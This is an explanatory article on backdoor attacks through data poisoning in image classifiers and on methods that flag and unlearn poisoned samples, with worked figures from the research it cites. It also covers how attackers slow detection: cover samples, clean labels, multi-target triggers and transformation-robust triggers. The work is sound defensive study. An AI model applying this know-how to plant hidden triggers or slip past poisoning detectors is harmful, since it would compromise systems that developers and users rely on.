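# Removing backdoors from neural networks by using the poisoned training samples that have been found

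## Backdoors, poisoned samples and what it means to unlearn them

A backdoor is a rule that a neural network learns in training and that makes it give an output chosen by an attacker whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. On other inputs the network behaves normally. Attackers usually plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the training set so that the network learns the rule when the developer trains it. A developer who later finds some of these poisoned samples can use them to remove the backdoor without training a new network from scratch. Researchers developed the main methods for this on image classifiers between 2021 and 2024.

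### How an attacker plants a backdoor

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class it can recognise. The class with the highest probability is its answer. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, numerical settings that can run into the millions. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error. The common choice of loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label attached to the image. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

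Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. For each weight, the training program computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a little the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Each step normally uses a small random batch of images. Images whose labels the network fails to predict tend to produce the largest gradients, so they change the weights the most. The procedure treats correct and incorrect labels the same way.

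Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed how an attacker can use this. They added copies of training images with a small mark in the corner, gave the copies false labels, and trained the network as usual. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, ran a version of the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They picked 500 of the training images, or 1%, turned 0.3% of the pixels white at the bottom right of each (about three pixels in a 32-by-32 image), and changed all 500 labels to class zero, airplane. In this attack, the white patch is the trigger, class zero is the target class, and 1% is the poisoning rate.

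Early in training, the network gives "airplane" a low probability for a patched dog with that label, so the loss is high and the image produces a large gradient. The dog's shape doesn't help predict the label, and neither do the shapes of the patched frogs and trucks. The patch is the one visible feature that all 500 poisoned images share. Weights that connect the patch to "airplane" (class zero) therefore lower the loss on every poisoned image at once, and they barely raise it on the other 49,500 images, where the patch does not appear.

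Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because the network still performs well on clean inputs. On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues ran 90 versions of the attack, one for each pair of true digit and false digit, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the networks assigned more than 99.9% of the marked images to the attacker's digit. The attack was less reliable on a traffic-sign detector. With a sticker-sized trigger, the detector labelled between 90% and 94% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, and its average accuracy on clean signs ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. It also mislabelled a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it.

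In that early work the attacker ran the whole training, as an outside contractor might. Most of the defences below assume a weaker attacker, who can tamper only with the data but needs to poison only a little of it. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tried six attacks on CIFAR-10 at various poisoning rates, and four of them succeeded almost every time at a rate of 0.5%, which is 250 images.

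### Attacks that leave the labels alone

The false labels can expose the attack, because a person who looks at a dog labelled "airplane" can see that the label is wrong. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. Even this crude filter exposed the attack, since the 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, many of them plainly mislabelled.

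An attacker might respond by patching only real airplanes and leaving their labels as they are, but this mostly fails. When Turner and colleagues patched a quarter of the images in the target class, the attack worked more than half the time for only one choice of target class. The network can already recognise these images by their content, so it learns to rely little on the patch. Turner and colleagues therefore distorted the airplanes slightly before adding the patch, which made them hard for a network to classify without giving a person cause to question the label. The network then learns to rely on the patch instead.

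Researchers call attacks with false labels dirty-label attacks and those with correct labels clean-label attacks, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still divides the field this way. Clean-label attacks are stealthier, but *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that they need a higher poisoning rate and have a lower success rate. The difference matters to a defender mainly when flagging poisoned samples, because a person checking the labels will not notice a clean-label sample.

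### Two situations for the defender

Some defenders control the training. Li and colleagues assume a developer who has a suspect dataset and can train on it in any way, but does not know whether any samples are poisoned, how many, or which ones. The developer has to spot suspicious samples during training and prevent the finished network from having a backdoor.

Goel and colleagues consider a later stage, when a developer has already trained a model, and perhaps deployed it, before learning from monitoring or a tip-off that someone tampered with the data. The developer still has the weights, the full training set and a list of samples known to be bad. Retraining is expensive and withdrawing the model may be worse, so the aim is to repair it in place. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) consider a harder variant in which the training data are gone and the developer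 must rely on a small set of stand-in samples with the same kind of corruption.

In both situations the developer ends up with a flagged set, the samples identified as poisoned and handed to the removal method, but the two sets have different properties. During training, an automatic rule picks the samples, and it may also pick clean ones or favour the poisoned samples that are easiest to spot. Goel and colleagues instead assume that the developer carefully inspects a random part of the data. In their CIFAR-10 example, a developer who examined 5,000 random images would expect to find about 50 of the 500 poisoned ones, and those 50 would be representative of the rest. This assumption is generous, and samples found through tip-offs about one bad source would not meet it.

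### Measuring the backdoor, the damage and the flags

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues leave out images that already belong to the target class, because a model without a backdoor would usually classify them the same way. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so in the running example the tester adds the white patch to the 9,000 test images that are not airplanes. If the model classifies 8,910 of them as airplanes, the attack success rate is 99%.

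Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. Goel and colleagues' poisoned CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 90.52%, which would not alarm a developer. A removal method should leave clean accuracy about the same.

Corrected accuracy is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to their true class. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) call it robust accuracy in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences. It reflects errors that attack success rate leaves out. Suppose that after removal the model classifies 90 of the 9,000 patched images as airplanes, 5,400 correctly, and the other 3,510 into other wrong classes. The attack success rate has dropped to 1%, but corrected accuracy is only 60% because the patch or the repair still makes the model misclassify many images.

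The two rates add up to at most 100% if the tester leaves the target class out of both. Wu and colleagues treat the shortfall from 100% as a measure of how badly a defence recovers the right answers, and found that it grows with the number of classes, from ten in CIFAR-10 to 200 in Tiny ImageNet. But part of that shortfall has nothing to do with backdoors. One of the networks in their comparison, when trained normally, reached a clean accuracy of 93.65% on CIFAR-10 and only 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet, and a repaired network can't be expected to do much better on patched images than a normally trained one does on clean images. Comparing corrected accuracy with clean accuracy is therefore safer than comparing it with 100%.

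Two further numbers describe the flagged set:

identified fraction = poisoned samples in the flagged set ÷ all poisoned samples

flagging precision = poisoned samples in the flagged set ÷ all samples in the flagged set

If the developer flags 60 images, 50 poisoned and 10 clean, the identified fraction is 50 out of 500 poisoned images, or 10%, and the precision is 50 out of 60 flagged images, or 83%. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) call the identified fraction the discovery rate in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*.

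Outside an experiment, defenders do not know the identified fraction because they do not know how many poisoned samples there are. Precision is easier to estimate, at least for dirty-label attacks, because the developer can look at the flagged images. Goel and colleagues nevertheless varied the identified fraction, from 10% to 100%, and assumed perfect precision. They left the complication of clean samples flagged by mistake to later work. Li and colleagues instead fixed the size of the flagged set. They typically poisoned 10% of the training data and flagged 1% of it, so the identified fraction could not exceed 10% even with perfect precision.

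### Forgetting for privacy and forgetting for repair

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model, and much of the work on it began with privacy. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand the erasure of their data, but deleting a record from a database does not remove its effect on a model's weights. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition of success, which is that nobody can tell the unlearned model from one trained from scratch on the remaining data. The people who ask for erasure specify which data must go, so the developer has the complete list. Retraining without those data is then the ideal, but it is expensive. Some methods speed up the retraining, and others adjust the weights directly to try to produce much the same model.

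Goel and colleagues use the term corrective unlearning for the case in which the developer has found only some of the bad data. If the developer flags 50 of 500 poisoned images, the other 450 remain among the 49,950 images the developer keeps, a poisoning rate of 0.9%. A model retrained on those images can learn the backdoor again, and in Goel et al.'s experiments it did. Retraining on the kept images is therefore not the ideal, a point that *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats. The right standard is a model trained only on the 49,500 clean images, but the developer cannot train that model without finding all the poisoned ones.

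Privacy unlearning and corrective unlearning also have different aims. Privacy unlearning generally reduces accuracy somewhat because it erases good data, and some methods deliberately push the model towards random answers on that data. In corrective unlearning, the model should instead give the correct answer, so that it classifies an image of a dog with the trigger patch as a dog. The developer also has no duty to keep the poisoned samples confidential and may study them freely, for instance to search for more. Goel and colleagues warn that such a search may be impossible in the worst case, when few samples have been flagged and the manipulation is subtle. In CIFAR-10, for example, each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and there are at most 500 poisoned examples to learn from.

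A BadNets trigger is far from the worst case for unlearning. Schoepf and colleagues describe corrupted data by their regularity, meaning how much the bad samples have in common. BadNets samples share a patch and a label, so they are about as regular as corrupted data can be. A network can therefore relearn the backdoor from a few overlooked samples, but a few flagged samples may also be enough to locate it in the network.

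### Two ways to use the flagged samples

One family of methods reverses training on the flagged samples. These methods use gradient ascent, which changes the minus sign in the update rule to a plus so that each step raises the loss on those samples. Anti-backdoor learning, by Li, Koren and colleagues, applies gradient ascent to the flagged samples while training normally on the rest. For an image of a dog with the trigger patch and the label "airplane", each ascent step lowers the probability the model assigns to "airplane".

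The other family of methods weakens the weights on which the flagged samples depend, without further training. Selective synaptic dampening, the best-known example, compares how sensitive the loss is to each weight on the flagged samples and on the remaining data, then shrinks the weights that matter much more to the flagged samples. This assumes that a backdoor occupies a small and separable part of the network. Gu and colleagues had found early signs of this in their traffic-sign detector, where three groups of neurons in one layer became active only when the trigger was present. They strengthened the attack by doing the opposite of dampening, multiplying the weights leading into those neurons by 20. After they retrained the network for Swedish road signs, as an unsuspecting user might, its accuracy on triggered signs was 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the multiplication. The multiplication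 also lowered accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%, which suggests that the backdoor was not completely separate from the rest of the network.

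## Flagging poisoned samples by how fast they are learned

Gradient ascent and dampening both need a set of samples flagged as poisoned. Anti-backdoor learning flags samples during training by how quickly the network learns them, because networks tend to learn poisoned samples sooner than clean ones.

### Faster learning on poisoned samples

Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, trained a small network on each version of the dataset, and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean training images across epochs (full passes through the training set). The loss fell faster on the poisoned images for all nine attacks. For six of them, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs, while the loss on clean images was still declining steadily.

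The three slower attacks were SIG, feature collision and the latent backdoor attack. SIG lays a faint wave pattern over the whole image, and the other two alter images to change how the network represents them internally. Li and colleagues conclude that networks learn stronger attacks faster. The three slower attacks did have the lowest success rates of the nine, but this is weak evidence because two of them still succeeded more than 99% of the time. With BadNets, the loss on poisoned images also fell faster at a poisoning rate of 10% than at 5% or 1%.

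The network learns poisoned samples quickly because they share a trigger that it can use as a shortcut. Clean images have no such shortcut, and some are hard to classify. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this fast learning, because a trigger that is hard to learn would either work less often or require more poisoned samples.

In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a two-layer side branch to a network, running straight from the input to the final classifier, and trained the two together on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Under five attacks, the side branch had a higher attack success rate and a lower clean accuracy than the main network in the early epochs. A very shallow network can therefore learn a backdoor before it has learned much else. But Zhu and colleagues warn that the branch may fail to capture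 a complex trigger early on, in which case the main network can learn it instead.

### Local gradient ascent

Li and colleagues tested the obvious way to use this observation, which is to train normally for a while and then flag the samples with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned by BadNets, only 26% of the images flagged after 20 epochs were poisoned, compared with the 10% that random flagging would give. By then the network has also learned many of the easier clean images, and their losses overlap with those of the poisoned ones.

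Stopping earlier and deleting the low-loss images would not solve the problem. The loss curves show averages, and some poisoned images still have a high loss after a few epochs. Some attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so the ones left behind may be enough to plant the backdoor.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the loss to keep the two groups apart for longer. Their technique, local gradient ascent, uses a threshold γ (gamma), which they set to 0.5:

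modified loss = sign(loss − γ) × loss

The sign function gives +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. With a threshold of 0.5, a sample with a loss of 1.2 is 0.7 above the threshold, so the sign is +1, the modified loss is also 1.2, and training lowers it as usual. A sample with a loss of 0.3 is 0.2 below the threshold, so the sign is −1 and the modified loss is −0.3. Training lowers this number too, for instance to −0.4, which raises the original loss to 0.4. Training therefore pushes each sample's loss toward the threshold.

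The first stage of anti-backdoor learning then goes as follows:

1. Train the network on the whole dataset for 20 epochs with the modified loss.
2. Compute the ordinary loss of every training sample and rank the samples.
3. Flag the 1% with the lowest loss, which on CIFAR-10 means 500 images.

Li and colleagues used the same threshold and flagged 1% of the training samples in all the main experiments. On CIFAR-10 the flagging took just under four minutes, less than a tenth of the normal training time. Training then continues on all the data, and in the last 20 epochs the method updates the network to increase its loss on the flagged samples.

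### Why poisoned samples stay below the threshold

The modified loss treats every sample alike, so it pushes a poisoned sample's loss back up as soon as that loss drops below 0.5. Li and colleagues say that the poisoned samples "escape" this constraint because their loss falls so much faster. That can explain why these samples get below the threshold first, but not why they are still below it many epochs later.

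With cross-entropy loss, how strongly a sample affects the network during training depends on the probability p that the network gives to the sample's label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's raw score for that label has size 1 − p. This size is 0.70 at a loss of 1.2 (p = 0.30), 0.26 at a loss of 0.3 (p = 0.74), and 0.02 at a loss of 0.02 (p = 0.98).

Once a sample's loss is far below the threshold, training therefore does little to raise it again. Poisoned samples also share the weights that link the trigger to the target class. One poisoned image with a loss of 1.2 pushes those weights about as hard as 35 poisoned images with a loss of 0.02 push them the other way. A few poisoned images with a high loss can thus keep the loss low for all the others. Clean images have less in common, so training on one lowers the loss on the others less. This explanation fits the formula,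 but Li and colleagues report no measurements that would confirm it.

Another possibility is that the training program applies the sign to the average loss of a batch rather than to each sample's loss. Training usually works with that average. The technique would then keep only the average near 0.5. In a batch with 10% poisoned images, the poisoned images could have a loss of almost zero while the clean ones stayed at about 0.56. The published formula applies the sign to individual samples, and a developer who reimplements the method should be aware of the difference.

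Much of the separation between clean and poisoned images comes from the technique's effect on the clean ones. Li and colleagues plotted the losses for thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 and found that the technique stopped the clean loss from converging. The gap between the clean and poisoned losses widened as the threshold rose, but training became less stable at 1.5.

The flooding loss, which other researchers had proposed as a way to limit overfitting, offers a useful comparison. With a flooding level b, it is:

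flooding loss = |loss − b| + b

With b at 0.5, a sample with a loss of 1.2 keeps the value 1.2, and a sample with a loss of 0.3 gets 0.7. Local gradient ascent would give the second sample −0.3, which differs from 0.7 only by a constant, and constants don't affect gradients. The two formulas therefore produce the same weight changes when applied to individual samples. As expected, Li and colleagues found that the two performed similarly against four attacks on CIFAR-10. Local gradient ascent did slightly better against two of them, which may reflect chance or a difference in implementation.

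They also tried a method without a threshold, training on softened labels and flagging the samples on which the network was most confident. This did much worse against three of the four attacks, perhaps because the network was about equally confident on clean and poisoned images.

### High precision, low identified fraction

Li and colleagues measured flagging precision for BadNets at a poisoning rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, GTSRB (traffic signs), and a 12-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection.

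| Dataset | Precision with ordinary training | Precision with local gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 89% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset | 21% | 100% |

Precision was 100% at all three thresholds tested, so the exact threshold seems to matter little for BadNets, which is also one of the easiest attacks to flag.

In a broader test, Li and colleagues flagged 1% of CIFAR-10 under six attacks and compared their method, ranking by loss, with activation clustering and spectral signatures, two earlier ways of finding poisoned samples from a network's internal activity. Ranking by loss had the highest precision on all six attacks. The earlier methods were precise on BadNets and Trojan, which both have compact triggers, but did poorly on the other four. Li and colleagues suggest that triggers covering the whole image produce less distinctive internal activity.

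None of this means that the method finds most of the poison. The size of the flagged set limits the identified fraction:

identified fraction = precision × isolation rate ÷ poisoning rate

The isolation rate is the size of the flagged set as a share of the training set. In the BadNets test on CIFAR-10, every flagged image was poisoned, so the method found 10% of the poisoned images, the ceiling mentioned earlier. The other 4,500 stayed in the data the method treats as clean. At a poisoning rate of 50%, a flagged set of the same size would contain only 2% of the poisoned images.

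At low poisoning rates, flagging a fixed 1% limits precision instead. If an attacker poisons 0.3% of CIFAR-10, or 150 images, then at least 350 of the 500 flagged images must be clean. With no poison, all 500 are clean, because the method still flags the lowest 1% of the ranking. The damage was modest on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, where the complete method reached a clean accuracy of 88.41%, against 89.12% for normal training.

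A developer could find more of the poison by flagging more samples, but precision then falls. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, tested the flagging stage of anti-backdoor learning on CIFAR-10 with larger flagged sets. Across seven attacks, most of them at a poisoning rate of 5%, this method found 90.6% of the poisoned samples on average and wrongly flagged 1.07% of the clean ones. Because clean samples greatly outnumber poisoned ones, even that small percentage lowers precision substantially, which works out to about 88% for BadNets and 68% for Trojan. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to some poisoned samples keeping a high loss and to some classes having a lower average loss than others, whether or not they contain poison.

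### Attacks that the network learns late

The main weakness of the ranking is that some successful backdoors are not learned early. In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested loss-based flagging on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with three attacks at poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3%. They flagged the 5% of samples with the lowest loss. The table gives the identified fraction.

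| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5% poisoned | CIFAR-10, 0.3% poisoned | ImageNette, 5% poisoned | ImageNette, 0.3% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner pattern, false labels | 95% | 2% | 99% | 43% |
| Faint pattern, correct labels | 93% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Blended trigger with cover samples | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 2% for the corner pattern is worse than chance. Flagging 5% of the images at random would find about seven or eight of the 150 poisoned images, and the ranking found about three. The network must have fitted many of the clean images before the poisoned ones. Yet without a defence, this attack reached a success rate of 99% by the end of training. That is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' claim that stronger attacks are easier to detect, at least if strength means attack success rate.

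The training schedule may explain part of the result. Guo and colleagues trained for ten epochs with a step size of 0.01 before ranking the samples, whereas Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs with a step size of 0.1. Guo and colleagues also don't mention local gradient ascent when they describe the ranking. When Li and colleagues tested the complete method at a poisoning rate of 1%, it cut the success rate of BadNets from 99.5% to 3%, which suggests that the flagging still worked at that rate. The poisoning rate at which flagging fails probably depends on both the schedule and the attack.

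Cover samples are a more serious problem, because they defeated the ranking at both poisoning rates. A cover sample is a training image that contains the trigger but has its correct label. The poisoned samples teach the network that the trigger means the target class, while the cover samples teach it to ignore the trigger. To fit both, the network has to learn a more complicated rule, which takes longer. Li and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that an attacker might keep the loss on poisoned samples high, but they said nobody yet knew how to do this without interfering with training. Cover samples do it through the data alone. They also make the attack less effective. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded only 82% of the time at a poisoning rate of 5%, and 51% at 0.3%.

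Attackers can also make a backdoor slower to learn by using several target classes with one trigger. In the extreme case on CIFAR-10, the trigger moves each image to the next class in the list, so a triggered airplane becomes an automobile and a triggered automobile becomes a bird. The network has to recognise the original class before it can give the attacker's answer, so it can't learn the backdoor much sooner than the ordinary task. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, tested anti-backdoor learning and five other defences against such attacks, and none worked reliably. They attribute the failure of anti-backdoor learning to the slower learning. However, these attacks are weaker than single-target attacks at low poisoning rates. At 0.2%, the success rate was 87.8% with one target class and 43.8% with ten, although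 Wang and colleagues improved on earlier versions by choosing the target classes carefully.

### Clean samples that look poisoned

Clean samples can also be wrongly flagged as poisoned when they are just as easy to learn. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) found that some clean samples end up with a loss similar to that of poisoned samples, and concluded that no fixed threshold can separate the two groups exactly.

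To solve this, Zhao and Wressnegger trained a second network to be as backdoored as possible. They trained it on the half of the data with the lowest loss and reversed training on the other half to raise its loss. They then ranked the data again with the new network and repeated the process over many rounds. As the network lost its ability to classify clean images, their loss rose and the poisoned images stood out. Most clean images from the target class still had a low loss, however, because the network was strongly biased towards that class. To separate these from the poisoned images, Zhao and Wressnegger had to use an earlier version of the network that could still recognise clean images.

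Even then, many clean images remained in the flagged set. With 10% BadNets poisoning on CIFAR-10 and a standard mid-sized network, they found all 5,000 poisoned images but also flagged nearly 4,000 clean ones, a precision of 56%. The false positives matter less for their purposes, because they discard the flagged samples and train a new network on the rest. Discarding some clean samples only shrinks the training set slightly, whereas a missed poisoned sample could restore the backdoor. In anti-backdoor learning, avoiding false positives matters more than finding every poisoned sample, because the method reverses training on whatever it flags.

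### Building on a small flagged set

A small, precise flagged set can also help find the remaining poisoned samples. Chen and colleagues used local gradient ascent to select the 1% of samples with the lowest loss and the 20% with the highest. They found the parts of the network that responded most differently to the two groups, used those parts to sort the whole dataset, and repeated the sorting several times. On CIFAR-10, this method found 99.95% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged only 0.06% of the clean ones. The method worked almost as well when they replaced 80% of the starting set with clean samples.

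But the starting set needs to contain some poison. When Guo and colleagues tested this method, it found 95% of the corner-pattern samples in CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5% and none at 0.3%. It also found none in the attack with cover samples.

Guo and colleagues' own method therefore uses two tests, both based on 100 images known to be clean. For backdoors the network learns early, the method flags training samples whose internal features are far from those of the clean images. For backdoors learned late, it compares each sample's label with the class whose clean images the sample most resembles. A network that hasn't yet learned the backdoor still classifies an image of a dog with the trigger patch as a dog, which doesn't match the label "airplane".

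At a poisoning rate of 0.3% on CIFAR-10, this combination flagged 86% to 100% of the poisoned samples, depending on the attack, and 2% to 3% of the clean ones. For the corner-pattern attack, it flagged roughly 1,500 clean images and 150 poisoned ones, a precision of about 9%.

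## Flagging by sensitivity to image changes and by tracing failures back

Ranking samples by loss fails when the network learns the backdoor late. Other detectors run after the network has learned the backdoor and look for traces of it in the network's features. These are the numbers that the last hidden layer produces for an image, which the final layer turns into class scores. ResNet-18, the network in most of the experiments below, produces 512 features per image. A newer approach traces a known mistake back to the training samples that caused it.

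### Two older statistical detectors

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, both from 2018, rest on the same idea. A backdoored network classifies both a real airplane and a dog with the trigger patch as "airplane", but it responds to wings in one image and to the patch in the other. The features of the two images should therefore differ, and the poisoned images should form a separate group among the training images labelled "airplane".

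Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, trained a network on the suspect data. For each class, they compressed each image's features to ten numbers and split the images into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. On handwritten digits with 10% poison, this sorted 99.97% of the images correctly. But k-means splits even clean classes in two, so the developer still has to decide whether either group contains poison. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while in poisoned classes one group was usually about as large as the number of poisoned images. A slower but more reliable test is to remove one group, retrain on the rest, and classify the removed images with the new network. It mostly assigns clean images to their labels and poisoned images to their original class. The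 developer can then correct the false labels and continue training. On the digits, this repair took 14 epochs, compared with 80 for retraining from scratch.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each image an outlier score instead. For each class, they computed the average features and found the direction v in which the images vary most around that average:

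outlier score = ((features − class average) · v)²

A compact group of poisoned images far from the clean ones stretches the class along the line between the two groups. The direction v then points roughly along that line, and the poisoned images get high scores. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups if

squared distance between the group averages ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. At a share of 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart, and at 1% about 24σ. Scores can still work when the groups are closer, but the formula shows why small amounts of poison are harder to find.

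In practice, the method found most of the poisoned images. Tran and colleagues added 250 poisoned images to one class of CIFAR-10 and removed the images with the highest scores. In their main results, this removed every poisoned image when the attack had succeeded at least 97% of the time, but left 57 when it had succeeded only 74% of the time. A backdoor that the network has learned less well apparently leaves a weaker trace in the features. Similarly, the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering separates poisoned from clean images poorly when the trigger is a single pixel.

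The method also flags many clean images. Because the developer does not know the target class, the published algorithm removes images from every class, and the number removed from each is 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of poisoned images. With 250 poisoned images and ten classes, it removes 375 per class, or 3,750 in total, so at most about 7% of the removed images are poisoned. One NIPS 2018 reviewer of the paper remained concerned that Tran and colleagues had not tested whether harmless outliers would interfere with the method.

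Attackers can also target the features directly. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) reports that earlier detectors are less effective when some images with the trigger keep their correct labels. The same tactic defeats loss-based flagging. Researchers still use spectral signatures, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) retunes them for models that process code.

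### Sensitivity to rotation and shifting

Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, studied how slight changes to images affect their features in a backdoored network. Dogs, frogs and trucks patched with the trigger have similar features in such a network because the trigger outweighs everything else in the picture. After a rotation, the features of each poisoned image moved close to those of clean images of its true class, while the features of clean images moved much less. Chen, Wu and Wang attribute this to overfitting. The trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, so the network learns to recognise it only in that form, whereas the training images show dogs in many shapes and positions.

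They measure the movement with a metric called feature consistency towards transformations (FCT):

FCT(x) = ‖f(x) − f(τ(x))‖²

Here x is an image, τ(x) is the same image after the transformation, and f gives the features. The squared double bars stand for the squared distance between the two sets of features, which is the sum of their squared differences. Despite the name, a high value means low consistency.

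Suppose a network has only two features. A patched dog image has the features (9, 1), close to those of airplanes. Rotating the image disrupts the trigger and changes the features to (2, 7), so the image's FCT is 7² + 6² = 85. Rotating a clean dog image changes its features from (1, 8) to (2, 7), so its FCT is 1² + 1² = 2.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train a new network on the suspect dataset for two epochs. On CIFAR-10, the attack already succeeds on more than 90% of the poisoned training images by then.
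2. Train it for a few more epochs with a loss that pushes the average features of different classes apart.
3. Rotate each training image by a random angle, shift it horizontally and vertically, and compute its FCT.
4. Treat the 20% of images with the lowest FCT as clean, the 5% with the highest as poisoned, and the other 75% as uncertain.

On CIFAR-10 this gives 10,000 supposedly clean images, 2,500 flagged ones and 37,500 uncertain ones. Chen, Wu and Wang built two defences on this split, one that trains a new network and another that repairs the backdoored one. The large uncertain group keeps borderline images out of the two sets these defences rely on most.

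### How good the split is

Chen, Wu and Wang used BadNets to poison 4,500 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of those outside the target class, and then measured precision on four standard networks.

| Network | Share of the "clean" set that is clean | Flagging precision |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 100% | 100% |
| DenseNet-161 | 99.93% | 21% |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 9% |

In some tests where precision for the clean set is given as 100%, about five poisoned images still ended up there. For the Blend attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, precision with ResNet-18 was also 100% for both sets under most transformations. At this poisoning rate, perfect precision means that the method flags 2,500 of the 4,500 poisoned images, or 56%.

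The ResNet-50 result is no better than chance, since the 4,500 poisoned images make up 9% of the dataset. But its "clean" set contained almost no poison, so most of the poisoned images must have ended up in the uncertain group, while some clean images moved even further. Chen, Wu and Wang suspect that squared distance works less well with many features, and ResNet-50 has 2,048, four times as many as ResNet-18. However, DenseNet-161 did better than ResNet-50 despite having 8,832 features, so the number of features can't be the whole explanation.

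Clean-label attacks cause a different problem, because a patched airplane labeled "airplane" also loses its trigger when rotated but then moves only a short distance, toward the other airplanes. In the two-feature example, it might move from (9, 1) to (8, 2), which gives an FCT of 2, the same as for the clean dog. After two epochs of ordinary training, the FCT values of clean and poisoned images overlapped under both clean-label attacks that Chen, Wu and Wang examined. The extra training in step 2 fixed this, increasing the squared distance between the average features of the poisoned and clean images in the target class from 0.25 to 4.96. Chen, Wu and Wang found this by experiment and do not explain why it works.

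The fixed quota also limits precision here, as it does in anti-backdoor learning. The clean-label attacks poisoned 10% of the target class, or 500 images, so even a perfect ranking could not exceed 20% precision.

Chen, Wu and Wang also replaced FCT with three other rankings and applied the same removal step each time. With FCT, the attack success rate fell below 0.5% for all four attacks tested. With the loss ranking from anti-backdoor learning, the rate stayed at 24.72% for Blend and was low for the other three attacks. Spectral signatures failed on three of the four attacks. The comparison is indirect because it measures the repaired network rather than the flagged sets.

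### Triggers that survive the change

FCT works only if the transformation disrupts the trigger and leaves the rest of the picture recognisable. Chen, Wu and Wang tried all 36 ordered pairs of six transformations. Precision was very low when both transformations were flips, because flipping an image twice restores the original. It was also somewhat lower when the second transformation erased a random rectangle, probably because the rectangle often missed the trigger.

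An attacker can exploit this. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) found that backdoors with a fixed trigger depend on the trigger's location and appearance, and proposed flipping or shrinking every input as a defence. It also proposed using transformations to make the attack withstand such changes. If a network has learned to recognise a rotated patch, an image of a dog with the patch will keep its airplane-like features after rotation, and its FCT will stay low.

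Ordinary training may have a similar effect. Developers often flip, crop or rotate training images at random to improve accuracy, a practice called data augmentation. Chen, Wu and Wang turned augmentation off for the network they use to compute FCT because it would interfere with learning the backdoor. A developer who wants to repair a deployed model trained with augmentation should therefore probably train a separate network without it for the flagging.

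With other kinds of change, poisoned images can be less sensitive than clean ones. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) adds small perturbations computed to change the network's answer. Under BadNets and Blend, the answers for most poisoned images stayed the same, so this method looks for unusually stable samples. The two findings are compatible because a rotation can disrupt the trigger, while a small perturbation may leave it intact and strong enough to outweigh the rest of the image.

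### Tracing a mistake back to the training data

In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) start from a test input that the model misclassifies because of the poison, then use influence functions to look for the training samples responsible. The method needs only one such input, which a developer may notice after deployment.

An influence function estimates how a model's loss on a test input would change if one training sample counted slightly more in training. The direct way to find out would be to retrain the model for each of the 50,000 samples. The influence function instead uses gradients from the finished model:

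influence = ∇L(test) · H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

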